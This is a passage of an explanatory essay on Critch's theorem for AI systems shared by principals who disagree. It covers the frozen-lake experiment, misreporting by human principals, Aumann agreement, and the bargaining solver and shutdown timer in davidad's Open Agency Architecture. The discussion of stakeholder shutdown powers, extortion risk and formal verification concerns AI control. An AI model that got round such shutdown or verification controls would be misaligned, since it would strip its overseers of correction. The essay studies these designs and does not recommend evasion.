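With equal weights, the machine's forecast starts at 55%, the average of the two nations' forecasts, which is close to the truth. As evidence shifts weight to Highland, the forecast moves towards 30%. The machine's predictions get worse in the long run because the two nations' opposite errors no longer cancel. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* criticizes models of market selection for similarly losing the accuracy that comes from balancing opposite biases. It looks for conditions under which markets avoid the problem, by letting some traders' beliefs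 depend partly on the market consensus.

A model can have a lower divergence than another despite a larger error in percentage points. Suppose a drought happens in 10% of years, and Coastland estimates the yearly chance at 1% while Highland estimates it at 25%. Coastland is off by 9 points and Highland by 15, but Coastland's divergence is 0.144 and Highland's is only 0.072. Highland gains a thousandfold advantage in priority after about 96 years, because Coastland loses far more relative priority in each drought than it gains in an ordinary year.

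If two models give the same probability to every observation, their weights don't change. But two models can be equally far from the truth in different directions, like forecasts of 80% and 20% for a wet year when the true chance is 50%. The ratio of their weights then has zero average growth, but each year still multiplies or divides it by 4. After 100 years, there is about a 62% chance that one nation has more than 1,000 times the other's weight. Blume and Easley prove in *The Market Organism* that two such traders both survive, and that each spends a positive fraction of the time with almost everything and a positive fraction with almost nothing. If a shared AI had to make one irreversible choice on a fixed date, luck would largely decide which of two equally good forecasters it served.

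All these examples assume that the principals never revise their forecasts. Critch's theorem also covers principals whose models learn, and for them the shift can be far slower. Suppose Coastland knows that the chance of a wet year is 50%, while Highland starts by treating every value of that chance as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. If exactly half the years are wet, the ratio is about 8 after 100 years and only about 80 after 10,000. If Highland had kept a fixed forecast of 60%, the ratio after 10,000 years would have more than 88 digits.

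Learning takes longer when there are more unknown quantities to estimate. If Highland also allowed for the chance of rain to differ after wet and dry years, Coastland's advantage after 10,000 years would be about 3,200. Blume and Easley find the same pattern in complete markets, where the learner with fewer unknown quantities does better, provided that the truth is among the possibilities each learner considers. A principal who enters the agreement with an open mind therefore risks much less than one with a fixed and slightly wrong opinion.

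### A robot on a frozen lake

In 2018, Desai and colleagues built a small agent that follows Critch's rule and called the approach *negotiable reinforcement learning*. They used a modified version of FrozenLake, a simple game in OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for learning programs. The agent moves north, south, east or west on a grid and earns a reward when it reaches a goal square.

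The two principals want different things and disagree about the ice:

- Principal 1 wants the agent to reach a square labelled 1 and believes that every move succeeds.
- Principal 2 wants it to reach a square labelled 2 and believes that each move fails with probability 0.2, which sends the agent to a neighbouring square it did not choose.

The agent always knows where it is but not which principal is right about the ice, and it starts with a weight of w₁ on principal 1 and 1 − w₁ on principal 2. Desai and colleagues computed its policy with *point-based value iteration*, a planning method that works out the best actions for a sample of possible beliefs instead of all of them. They used 331 sample points, then ran the same policy in a world without slipping and one with it.

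In the world without slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2 in the top-right corner. Each successful move lowered its belief in principal 2's model. By frame 9 it had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned down towards goal 1. Principal 1 had given each move a probability of 1 and principal 2 had given it 0.8, so each move multiplied the ratio of principal 1's weight to principal 2's by 1.25. Whatever the starting weight, eight moves multiplied this ratio by about 6, and multiplying it by 1,000 would have taken 31 moves.

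In the slippery world, the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. The early slip was partly luck, since even on slippery ice there is a 17% chance that eight moves in a row succeed. An agent on the first route would then turn towards goal 1, although principal 2 was right. If it slipped before arriving, it would turn back towards goal 2.

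Desai and colleagues also tested whether the losing principal would want to end the cooperation during the run. At each point on the two routes, they simulated the rest of the run 100 times in the world as the losing principal imagined it, and averaged the rewards. Principal 2 expected a good result until frame 9, when its estimate began to fall sharply. Principal 1's estimate collapsed as soon as the agent slipped. A principal can therefore stay satisfied while its weight shrinks and object only when the agent's behaviour changes, by which time it may have lost most of its influence.

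The experiment shows that an ordinary planning program can compute such a policy and that the agent's change of sides is visible in its behavior. The theorem had already established which way the weights would move. In each world, one of the two principals was exactly right, so the experiment did not test the more realistic case in which everyone is wrong. The researchers set the starting weight themselves, and the principals had no fallback and did not bargain. The experiment also did not compare the agent with one that kept its weights fixed, so it does not measure how much the principals gained from the bet.

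In the published reviews of the paper by Desai and colleagues, the reviewers made similar complaints. One wanted more experiments, in a world the agent can see only in part, as in the theorem. Another pointed out that the grid has very few states and that the work is not really reinforcement learning, because the agent calculates its actions from models it already has instead of learning from rewards. Two of the three reviewers doubted that real principals could state their beliefs precisely enough for the method.

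One of these reviewers also thought the method would discourage cheating, because a principal gains from supplying a model that explains the observations well. The rate formula partly supports this, since a principal who believes p but reports q should expect the logarithm of its weight to grow more slowly, by D(p‖q) per observation. But the machine also uses the reported beliefs to estimate how much each action would help that principal, so the formula does not rule out the misreporting that Critch warned about.

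There seems to have been little direct follow-up on negotiable reinforcement learning by October 2026, although researchers may have studied the same problem under other names. The first papers left open several questions that would matter in practice. Critch's model assumes a clear boundary between the machine and its environment, an assumption that fails if someone can copy or simulate the machine. He worried that the parties might then unknowingly give it a policy that left it open to extortion. Critch and Russell also wanted models in which the principals keep some active control after the machine starts work. In the frozen lake experiment, principal 2 could only watch the agent turn away, but a government in that position might try to take back control of the machine.

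## Whether accurate prediction should decide whose interests are served

After three wet years, the shared AI gives Coastland's interests 64 times the weight of Highland's. Yet Highland's patients are as ill as before, and a cure would help them just as much. Democracies do not take the vote away from citizens who misjudge the economy. It seems equally wrong for an AI to give people's interests less weight because their government forecast the rain badly.

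### What the principals agreed to

Critch grants that rewarding the better predictor in this way is "a little counterintuitive", but replies that it follows from Pareto optimality, so principals who refuse it at the start give up improvements that all of them want. On this view, Highland accepted less influence in wet years in exchange for more in dry ones, which was a very good trade by its own forecast, so the machine is not punishing it.

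This reply works better against Highland's government, which signed the contract, than against its patients, most of whom had no part in the forecast. The agreement also rests on opposite forecasts, so a designer who disregards such spurious unanimity can reject the premise and keep the weights fixed.

Safety is another reason to limit the shift. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda by Critch and David Krueger, suggests that shared governance can make AI safer because each group can limit risks that only the other would take, for example to further a political agenda. Once 98.5% of the priority has moved to Coastland, Highland can do very little to limit the risks Coastland takes.

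A designer can keep the bets but guarantee each principal a minimum. Suppose the AI must leave each nation with at least its fallback, 25 for Coastland and 30 for Highland, whatever the weather has been. If most years are wet, the AI can run the energy programme with probability only 62.5%, and otherwise runs the medical one. This gives Highland 30 and Coastland 44.25. If most years are dry, it runs the medical programme with probability 5/6, which gives Coastland 25 and Highland 52.

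| Contract and forecast used | Coastland | Highland |
|---|---|---|
| No minimums, each nation's own forecast | 55.6 | 55.0 |
| Minimums, each nation's own forecast | 42.2 | 49.7 |
| No minimums, every year 50% likely to be wet | 39 | 36 |
| Minimums, every year 50% likely to be wet | 34.6 | 41 |

By their own forecasts, both nations lose from the guarantee, Coastland 13.4 and Highland 5.3, so the policy is no longer Pareto optimal in Critch's sense. But it is still better for both than the coin toss, which was worth 39 to Coastland and 36 to Highland. Under any forecast the two nations shared, the guarantee would only move utility from one to the other and could not make both worse off, because the AI always chooses between the same two programmes. How much the loss matters therefore depends on whether the designer measures each nation's interests by that nation's own forecast.

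### When the losing side wants to leave

Highland would still be content with the original contract after one wet year. It would expect the next two years to be dry with probability 0.64, which makes the contract worth 42.7 to it. After a second wet year, the AI is certain to choose energy, and Highland will get 12. Highland will then want to leave if it still can and would get its fallback of 30.

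Highland might not admit that it was wrong, either. Its model gave three wet years in a row a probability of 0.8%, so it can blame bad luck, and it still gives the next year only a 20% chance of being wet. From Highland's point of view, the machine is about to give the research programme to a party that won its bet by luck.

The reply is that both nations gain, at signing, from making the contract hard to break. If either could leave at any time and still receive its fallback, the AI would have to guarantee each nation at least that much after every weather record, as in the contract with guaranteed minimums. By the nations' own forecasts, the ability to commit is therefore worth 13.4 to Coastland and 5.3 to Highland, so each should want a machine that neither can stop alone.

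The first papers do not explain how to build one, and Critch and Russell make it a condition that the principals stay willing to uphold the contract. In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger describe the 2017 theorem as a condition for plans that are Pareto optimal by the stakeholders' own beliefs "before the plan is executed". They compare such plans to company bylaws, which directors can accept in advance partly because they set out how someone may leave after a dispute. They also suggest it might help if the system could model how its governing committee's deliberations would turn out when one member is considering leaving to compete with the rest.

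Critch and Krueger's proposals for control could make it harder to hold stakeholders to a contract. They want the overseers of a powerful AI to be able to shut it down if it malfunctions. For some systems they would require every stakeholder to agree to a shutdown, and for others they would let any one stakeholder order it. The simplest form of shared control is a program that runs only after several users have each entered a password. But a nation that can shut down the system alone can also threaten to do so unless the others reopen the contract. Critch and Krueger recognize that such a threat could be abused, especially once society depends on the system, and would give the power only to trustworthy institutions and make it revocable.

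A designer might separate the two purposes by letting any nation pause the machine for an inspection but requiring it to restart with the same priorities. That would protect the contract only if the pause did not give the losing nation time to build its own AI. A single stakeholder's right to stop a dangerous machine seems more important than settling a bet about the weather. A designer who cannot separate the two purposes should therefore probably accept the guaranteed minimums, despite their drawbacks.

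### Certainty and permanent loss

Principal 1 permanently lost all its priority after a single slip on the frozen lake, because it had given slipping zero probability. This seems far too harsh for one mistake, particularly since a zero may only mean that whoever wrote the model left something out.

A principal can avoid this problem by allowing for a small chance of error. Suppose principal 1 had given each move a 1% chance of slipping instead of none. The first slip would have divided its weight relative to principal 2's by 20, because principal 2 gave slipping a probability of 20%. Each successful move would then have multiplied the ratio by 0.99/0.8, or about 1.24, so about 14 successful moves would have restored the ratio to its value before the slip. If the agent never slipped, principal 1's relative weight would grow by a factor of 1.24 per move instead of 1.25.

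A principal can protect itself more thoroughly by giving some probability to another principal's whole model. Suppose Highland gives 99% to its own weather model and 1% to Coastland's. Highland's probability for any weather record is then at least a hundredth of Coastland's, so if the two start with equal weights, Coastland can never have more than 100 times Highland's priority. After ten wet years, the ratio would be almost exactly 100, compared with about a million under the original forecasts. By then Highland would expect wet years almost as strongly as Coastland, so the ratio would stop growing. If Highland's original model is right, Highland loses at most 1% of its relative weight by protecting itself this way.

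This protection does not replace a guaranteed minimum, because the AI would still choose energy if Highland had a hundredth of Coastland's weight. If neither nation's model includes a volcanic eruption, mixing the two models will not help when one occurs. The designer would also have to give a little probability to every observation the machine can receive.

A principal might also mean its zero literally. It would then rather trade away any influence it would have after the event it considers impossible. A designer who imposes the 1% overrides that preference and breaks Pareto optimality as judged by the principal's stated beliefs. This is easy to justify when the zero is an oversight, as most zeros probably will be, because a principal's modellers can't list everything that might happen.

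### Why honest reporting need not pay

Critch's rule needs to know what the principals believe, and a principal may do better by lying. A calculation for an invented case, which does not appear in Critch's papers, shows how. The AI will divide one unit of computing time between Coastland and Highland after it sees whether the year is wet or dry, and each nation's utility is the logarithm of its share. If Coastland reports probability q(s) for state s and Highland reports r(s), Critch's rule gives Coastland the share

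x(s) = w₁q(s) / [w₁q(s) + w₂r(s)].

Coastland's real probabilities are p(s), so it wants the report that maximises Σ p(s) × log x(s). A small increase in q(s) raises this sum at the rate p(s) × [1 − x(s)] / q(s). At the best report, the rate must be the same in every state, since otherwise Coastland could gain by moving some reported probability from one state to another. Therefore

q(s) is proportional to p(s) × [1 − x(s)].

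Coastland's best report for each state is proportional to its true probability for that state times Highland's share in that state. Reporting the truth is best only if Highland's share is the same in both states, which happens only if the two forecasts already agree.

With equal weights and forecasts of 80% and 20% for a wet year, Coastland does best by reporting 60%. In the table, "worth" means the fixed share that a nation, judging by its own true forecast, would value as much as the gamble.

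| Reported chance of a wet year | Coastland's share if wet | Coastland's share if dry | Worth to Coastland | Worth to Highland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest: 80% and 20% | 80% | 20% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| Only Coastland lies: 60% and 20% | 75% | 33% | 63.8% | 54.8% |
| Both lie: 67% and 33% | 67% | 33% | 58.0% | 58.0% |

Coastland gains by pretending to agree with Highland more than it does. It gives up a little of its large share in wet years and gets much more in dry years, when an honest report would have left it with only a fifth. If each nation tells the lie that serves it best given the other's report, they end up at 67% and 33%. Both are then worse off than if they had been honest, but better off than with an equal split, which is worth 50%.

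Honesty still maximizes the expected logarithm of Coastland's relative weight. But Coastland wants computing time, and once it has 80% of the total, extra weight brings it very little more.

Economists have measured the same incentive to misreport in markets. *Incentive ratio* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) studies a Fisher market, where buyers with fixed budgets divide up a set of goods. In one version, each buyer's utility is the product of the quantities it receives, each raised to a power, and the powers add up to 1. Taking logarithms of the utilities turns this version into the problem above, with budgets as weights, powers as probabilities and a separate good for each state. In the paper's example, a buyer with powers of 1/4 and 3/4 raises its utility from 0.570 to 0.586 by reporting 1/2 and 1/2.

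Chen and colleagues also prove that no buyer in such a market can raise its utility by more than a factor of about 1.445 by lying, if the others' reports stay fixed. In this setting, their example of a gain close to that limit would be a weak principal facing a strong one that is almost certain of a wet year. The weak principal believes the chance of a wet year is 37% but reports near certainty. Lying gets it a much larger share in a wet year, and it still gets almost everything in a dry year because its rival has claimed almost nothing there.

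Typical gains are smaller. In simulated markets with 10 to 30 buyers and 10 to 100 goods, the largest gain was 15%, and sometimes none of the lies that Chen and colleagues tried helped. They drew the lies at random, so a buyer who calculated the best one would gain more. The earlier *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2016) finds that the gain falls to zero as the market becomes large, which is reassuring for a system with millions of users but not for one that serves two nations.

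The limit of 1.445 also assumes that the parties are dividing something that belongs to none of them. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) finds that when people trade goods they already own, lying can raise someone's utility without bound. Nations that contribute their own chips, data and electricity to a shared AI may be closer to this second case.

In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger look for a system whose stakeholders would not regret having been honest, and take the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction as a model. Bidders in that auction pay according to the loss they cause the others, so they cannot gain by misstating what something is worth to them. But this requires money or some other payment outside the bargain, and a 2020 theorem by Bahel and Sprumont shows that few rules can prevent gains from lying without one. Critch and Krueger also suggest that stakeholders could report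 to the AI in private. This would help, because Coastland can't calculate its best lie without knowing Highland's report. But Critch assumes that the principals have common knowledge of one another's beliefs, which makes their disagreement credible but also easier to exploit, and private reporting would conflict with that assumption.

### Whether ideal principals would disagree at all

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if people have the same prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the people have seen quite different evidence. Critch discussed this theorem in his podcast interview. If Coastland and Highland met both conditions, they could not remain at 80% and 20%, so the machine would have no bet to settle.

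The proof starts from the set of all situations that remain possible given the two nations' common knowledge. In each of them, Coastland's probability for a wet year is 80%, whatever evidence Coastland has seen. The average over the whole set is therefore also 80%, and under the shared prior this is the probability of a wet year given the set. The same argument for Highland gives 20%, but a single prior cannot give two different probabilities for a wet year given the same set.

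Two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree if those opinions are not common knowledge. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, a, b, c and d, and an event that occurs in a and d. The first person learns whether the state is one of a and b or one of c and d, and the second learns only whether it is d. If the state is a, the first gives the event a probability of 1/2, the second gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. But the second person thinks the state might be c, in which case the first would not know whether the second's probability was 1/3 or 1. Their opinions are therefore not common knowledge.

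*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) replaces common knowledge with an approximate version and proves that people with a common prior can then disagree only by a limited amount, which is small when the approximation is good. Critch and Krueger cite a 2005 result by Scott Aaronson that two people with a common prior can come within ε of agreement by exchanging about 1/ε² bits. For one percentage point, about 10,000 bits are enough, which is roughly a page of text.

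Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* notes that critics of Aumann's theorem have mostly attacked its assumption of a common prior. Aumann attributes to Harsanyi the view that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann concedes that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. But he adds that they may suspect each other of systematic bias or of ignoring unpleasant information.

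*The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (Morris 1995) asks why economists let each person have a personal utility function but not personal probabilities, although Savage's theory derives both from the person's choices. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) gives a reason for treating probabilities differently from utilities. It argues that a rational person's prior must be consistent with their beliefs about how they came to have it. Suppose Coastland's officials expect wet years only because they grew up in Coastland, and they accept that their upbringing had nothing to do with the chance of rain. By Hanson's standard, they should not keep that prior. It follows that two people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior. A later post, *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, calls Hanson's argument "not clearly right" but worth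 careful thought. That seems fair, since the argument requires people to form beliefs about a time before they had any.

Critch's theorem applies to ideal principals only if Hanson is wrong or the principals disagree about the origins of their priors. If ideal principals share a prior and their opinions are common knowledge, they make the same predictions, and the weights on their interests never change. If they start from different priors, the weights do change, but the winner gains priority because its prior happened to fit the world, not because it collected better evidence or reasoned more carefully. Accuracy therefore gives an ideal principal no moral claim to more influence, and the only justification left for the shift is that both sides wanted the bet.

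Real governments also disagree because they keep secrets, make mistakes and misunderstand each other. A more accurate forecast may reflect real work, but the contract would also reward a nation for hiding what it knows until the other has signed. Critch says in a footnote that his theorem needs only a "persistent disagreement" that the machine cannot mediate, so the sensible order is to mediate first and bet on whatever disagreement is left. In ARCHES, he and Krueger propose an automated service that would trace a dispute to its sources and flag an overseer's conflicts of interest. They warn that the service could produce groupthink if it put agreement above truth, and that someone could use it to manipulate the overseers' beliefs.

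## The bargaining solver in the Open Agency Architecture, 2022 to 2023

Critch's theorem describes policies that suit principals who disagree, but two governments would still need a way to turn their wishes into one such policy. The Open Agency Architecture, which davidad proposed in December 2022, is a design for that whole process, and the bargaining solver is one of its components.

davidad's limited aim is to find out how an AI system could help end the acute risk period without adding catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. That period is roughly the years in which somebody could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe. He accepts that this aim avoids the central problem of AI alignment, if that problem is to build a system people would happily defer to forever.

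The plan depends on four hypotheses:

- People and AI services can write a model of the world that is accurate enough to plan with and that a group of humans fully understands.
- A list of understandable safety features is enough to make an existential catastrophe unlikely.
- Software can prove how well a trained policy does on those features, within the model.
- Training can produce capable policies that work for a fixed period and avoid locking in their effects.

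If any of these is false, davidad expects to find out before deployment, which would make the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is plausible for the technical parts, since a missing proof is easy to notice. An unfair bargain is harder to notice, because every proof can succeed even if the policy neglects people whom nobody recorded as stakeholders.

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, April 2023) explains the design, drawing on conversations with davidad, who proofread it. It traces the design's name and many of its broad ideas to Eric Drexler. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argues against giving a large task to one agent that plans and acts in secret. He would have some AI systems propose many plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline. The same powerful model could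 fill several of these roles, because the safety comes from keeping the roles apart and the plans readable. Drexler's model has no bargaining solver. People supply the goals as prompts, and he defers the question of how AI might help them align those goals. davidad's design adds a bargaining solver to answer that question, and it uses formal proofs where Drexler relies on independent critics.

### One decision from agenda to deployment

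Suppose Coastland and Highland are the stakeholders and use this architecture to choose their research programme. For now, both accept that the pilot reactor has a 50% chance of working.

An agenda-setting system first helps the stakeholders' representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. They might include energy and medicine but leave out a border dispute. This choice affects the result because a Nash bargain depends on which issues the parties negotiate together.

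AI services called modellers then write a formal description of how the world works, and people check it much as programmers review each other's code. Some of these services search for events that the model allows but that would astonish an expert. For example, if the model allows the reactor to run without coolant, the engineers know the model is missing something. A version-control system records every change and which stakeholders have reviewed it. It also records where stakeholders defer to each other and where they agree to disagree.

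Other services, the elicitors, help each nation express its wishes in the terms of the world model. They also look for futures that satisfy the written wishes but that people would hate. Highland might ask for "cures", see a future in which the cures exist but no hospital can afford them, and add a condition about price. Each nation's preference model has its own version control, because a change to the world model can alter what an earlier wish refers to. If the modellers split "energy" into reactors and solar power, Coastland has to say which it meant.

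Next, training produces policies that do well under various weightings of the wishes, such as the energy-only policy when Coastland's weight is high. A verified simulator then searches for ways each policy could go wrong. Because the world model is a credal set, the simulator can search many possible worlds for a bad one instead of testing only the average. It uses a branch-and-bound algorithm, which divides the possibilities into groups, calculates how bad each group could be, and skips any group that cannot contain the worst case. AI systems suggest where to look first, and bad suggestions slow the search but cannot make its result wrong.

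The bargaining solver calculates what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and selects a policy. The stakeholders then receive reports on the selected policy and on where the world is heading without it. They vote on whether to deploy it, and a weighted majority decides unless a weighted majority prefers another procedure. Once deployed, the policy makes only high-level decisions and passes detailed work, such as controlling a robot, to narrower policies that run for a very short time.

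### What the solver computes

The December post specifies only that the solver selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution, with randomness from a verifiable source, and does not name a particular rule. A May 2023 roadmap for a prototype, by Turan, Collins and colleagues including davidad, calls automated Nash bargaining "a promising approach", so the choice was still open.

Turan and colleagues describe a calculation in two stages. The solver first lists the Pareto-optimal decisions, or a representative sample if there are too many. It then assigns them probabilities that make the product of the stakeholders' gains as large as possible. For the two nations, the first stage removes monthly switching and keeps energy-only, test-first and medicine-only. If the fallback is 25 for Coastland and 30 for Highland, the second stage gives test-first a probability of 68%, medicine-only 32% and energy-only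 zero. The resulting lottery is worth 41.4 to Coastland and 42.4 to Highland.

The solver randomises because the available policies are too few. Test-first alone would give Highland a gain of only 4, medicine-only would leave Coastland below its fallback, and no policy lies between them, however many weightings the training uses. Turan and colleagues note that a lottery is unnecessary when the set of decisions is already convex. For example, a council dividing a budget between a park and a library can compromise by splitting the money, but it has no such option when it must choose one site for a hospital.

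When a choice is made by lottery, whoever controls the random numbers controls the outcome. If Coastland ran the draw, Highland would suspect cheating every time it lost. davidad suggests a source like drand, a network of independent organisations that jointly publish a new random number at regular intervals. Nobody can know a number in advance unless enough of the organisations collude, and anyone can check afterwards that it is genuine. The nations could agree today to use the number published at noon tomorrow, and to choose test-first if it falls in the lowest 68% of possible values. They must fix the time and the rule beforehand, or someone could wait for a convenient number.

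The order of the draw and the vote also matters, and the post does not specify it. If the draw comes first and selects medicine-only, Coastland will get 18, less than its fallback of 25, so it has good reason to vote against deployment. If each nation can block the policy, the lottery is worth only 32.7 to Highland, because its favourite result would always be vetoed. The stakeholders should therefore vote on the lottery as a whole and draw the number only after approving it.

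### What counts as no deal

Nash's rule also needs a disagreement point, which the December post does not specify. The status quo is an obvious candidate because the stakeholders compare the policy with it in the review, but they do so only after the solver has chosen.

davidad's first code for two parties used something else. According to Turan and colleagues, the disagreement point was "Random Dictator". In this arrangement, chance picks one party, and that party chooses whatever it likes. Coastland would choose energy-only and Highland medicine-only, so with equal chances the fallback is worth 39 to Coastland and 36 to Highland. The Nash deal then moves in Coastland's favour, to 44.4 and 40.1.

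This fallback has three advantages. The solver can calculate it from the policies it already has, without predicting an arms race. A nation gains nothing by threatening to build a rival AI, because the threat is not part of the calculation. And some deal is always at least as good as the fallback for everyone, since the fallback is itself a lottery over available policies.

However, real governments can refuse to sign. If Highland could get 42 on its own, it would reject a deal worth 40.1 to it, even though another deal, worth about 33 to Coastland and 48 to Highland, would suit both. Using a random dictator as the fallback also favours parties with extreme wishes. Suppose Highland discovers a medical programme that is worth 61 to it, compared with 60 for its previous best option, but ruins Coastland's economy and is worth nothing to Coastland. A Highland dictator would choose the programme,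 so the fallback becomes 30 for Coastland and 36.5 for Highland. Coastland's share of the Nash deal then drops from 44.4 to 39.6, even though the solver never recommends the programme.

In *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game*, Salamanca bases a theory of bargaining between parties with private information on a milder version of random dictatorship. Each party has the same chance of becoming dictator, but the dictator must leave the others willing to take part. If the solver used this version as its fallback, and each dictator had to leave the other nation with at least its no-deal value, the ruinous programme would make no difference.

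| Disagreement point | Coastland's and Highland's fallbacks | Nash deal |
|---|---|---|
| Each builds its own AI | 25 and 30 | 41.4 and 42.4 |
| Random dictator | 39 and 36 | 44.4 and 40.1 |
| Random dictator, with the ruinous programme | 30 and 36.5 | 39.6 and 43.7 |
| Conditional random dictator | 39.4 and 42.4 | 40.4 and 43.1 |

Unlike the plain version, the conditional version requires an estimate of what each nation could get alone. The estimate seems worth making for governments that can walk away. A town council dividing its budget needs it less, because no councillor can leave with a share of the money.

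### Bargaining over catastrophes

Most of the wishes in davidad's design are safety requirements, which are much coarser than wishes like "cheap energy" or "cures". Each requirement gives a possible future a score of zero if that future avoids a certain kind of harm and a negative score otherwise. Kolly and Segerie report davidad's analogy that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels.

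davidad prefers such requirements to extrapolated volition partly because people judge outcomes badly. Their judgements vary from person to person and even between two descriptions of the same situation. Laws have reduced harm by drawing increasingly precise lines around what is definitely bad, and he wants formal requirements to do the same. He believes that humanity can get through the present stage without teaching an AI very much about human values. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (August 2023), he proposes to specify the absence of a catastrophe, perhaps with a handful of limited tasks such as supplying clean water, which would buy humanity time.

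Many of the requirements would protect boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. davidad told Kolly and Segerie that such a system could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer happens inside the boundary. Much of Highland's medical programme would therefore be outside the system's scope.

The coarse requirements also protect people who are not represented in the bargaining. davidad wants a minimum of good outcomes as well as a limit on bad ones, such as everyone having access to enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. If the solver may consider only policies that meet this condition, a careless or selfish bargain can still waste an opportunity, but it cannot make an unrepresented group destitute.

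The division of the gains also matters less when failing to agree risks catastrophe. Suppose that without a deal each nation faces a 20% chance of a catastrophe, which both value at −1,000, and that the shared AI would remove the risk. The fallbacks drop to −180 and −176. Even energy-only, which Highland would normally refuse, now leaves it 188 better off than no deal. The Nash rule selects test-first without a lottery.

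davidad relies on something like this when he argues that governments would join. In his answer on governance for Kolly and Segerie, he notes that the argument works only if decision-makers believe that they might face an existential catastrophe even if they win the race. But the Nash rule can reward a nation that does not believe it. If Coastland's fallback is −180 and Highland sees no danger and keeps its fallback of 30, the solver picks medicine-only. Highland gets everything it wants because it is less afraid. A nation that *does* see the danger therefore has a reason to hide its fear, unless the solver uses one shared estimate of the risk.

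### How long a bad bargain lasts

A time limit makes such mistakes less harmful. davidad suggests that the founding coalition might let the top-level policy run for some number of decades, weighing the harm of being stuck with one policy against the time researchers need to find a more ambitious solution. A nation that negotiates badly would then lose influence for one term and could bargain again afterward.

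Kolly and Segerie describe shorter limits, such as a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow ones. They report that davidad was optimistic about requirements that would keep people safe for a few weeks until someone found a better solution, but they worry that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky. A short limit gives people more chances to correct a safety mistake, but governments have more reason to negotiate over a long one, because with weekly terms a nation that expected to be stronger next week could wait.

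Training would enforce the time limit by making the reward negative if a policy is still running after its time is up, so the policy would learn to stop. davidad calls this a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button. The stakeholders could also delete a malfunctioning top-level policy and repeat the earlier steps.

A time limit prevents permanent control by one policy, but it does not undo what the policy has built. davidad expects an initial period in which the system constructs "planetary-scale infrastructure", and whoever controls that infrastructure will start the next negotiation from a better position. If the first term reduces Highland's fallback from 30 to 20 and nothing else changes, the next Nash deal will give Highland 37.4 instead of 42.4. The effects of one bad bargain can therefore carry over to the next unless the first agreement also limits what the system may change.

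### Whom the solver counts

Kolly and Segerie object that the design replaces a technical problem with a political one. Instead of making an AI's goals match human values, the designers train it on whatever the stakeholders negotiate. Four things remain unsettled:

- who the stakeholders are, whether countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies, generations or people not yet born
- how they are represented
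- how much weight each one has
- how to measure what each one gains or loses in every scenario

davidad has a procedure for the last of these. Elicitors record each stakeholder's goals, and the solver evaluates every policy against them. He also wants stakeholders to be able to supply differing world models, which makes the measurement harder.

He concedes that imposing the architecture is not enough and that its supporters must propose "something substantive" about who should have bargaining power, such as citizens' assemblies or elected representatives. A randomly selected citizens' assembly can include people whom a government ignores. But neither body can include people not yet born, and someone would still have to decide how many seats each country gets.

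That decision can change the deal substantially. Suppose Coastland registers its three provinces as separate stakeholders with identical wishes, and the solver uses the plain product with a random dictator. Coastland's wishes now count three times in the product, and its provinces have a 75% chance of providing the dictator. The deal shifts from 44.4 for Coastland and 40.1 for Highland to about 54.3 and 28.7, which leaves Highland with less than the 30 it could get alone. Three of the four stakeholders would vote for this deal in the review. The designers could prevent this by making the provinces share one stakeholder's power, but they would first have to decide that Coastland was one party.

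Kolly and Segerie hope that most stakeholders would put humanity's survival first and that testers would find and remove harmful requests, but they are unsure how robust the approach is. The second hope depends on who decides which requests are harmful. A government with that power could remove an opponent's wishes before the bargaining begins.

davidad's reply to the political objection is mostly that the alternatives are worse. He argues that governments are more likely to build a safe AI together if they can see how everyone would share control of it. The architecture also gives regulation a purpose besides safety, namely a fair distribution of the benefits. This is a good reason to include some bargaining mechanism, but it leaves open which one and with what weights.

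### The S-process

The annex to Kolly and Segerie's post, much of which davidad wrote, contains a timetable for the plan. Under this timetable, somebody must work out the missing bargaining mechanism, "a bit like the S-process", before AI companies commit to the plan in late 2024 or 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process to allocate charitable grants for donors such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

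A donor appoints several recommenders, who study the applications. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve by estimating how useful the first dollar would be, the total at which an extra dollar would be useless, and how quickly the value falls in between. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much money to entrust to each. After the recommenders discuss and revise their estimates, a program simulates the spending in small steps, such as $1,000. At each step, it allocates the money to the recommender the donor currently most wants to fund, and then to the applicant for whom that recommender most values an extra dollar. The program then updates the values and repeats this until the money runs out.

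According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the method generally favours grants that at least one recommender is excited about over grants that all of them like. In that round, which had about $19 million in recommended grants, the Topos Institute received $213,000 entirely on the recommendation of one three-person panel. The other two panels gave it nothing, and so did a simulated recommender based on the average of everyone's opinions.

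The S-process suits an architecture with many stakeholders in some ways. A minority with a strong interest in one project can fund it without majority support. Recommenders state their values as curves, so the program can calculate what they would do in situations they never discussed. But the simulation does not look for the trades that a bargaining solver is meant to find.

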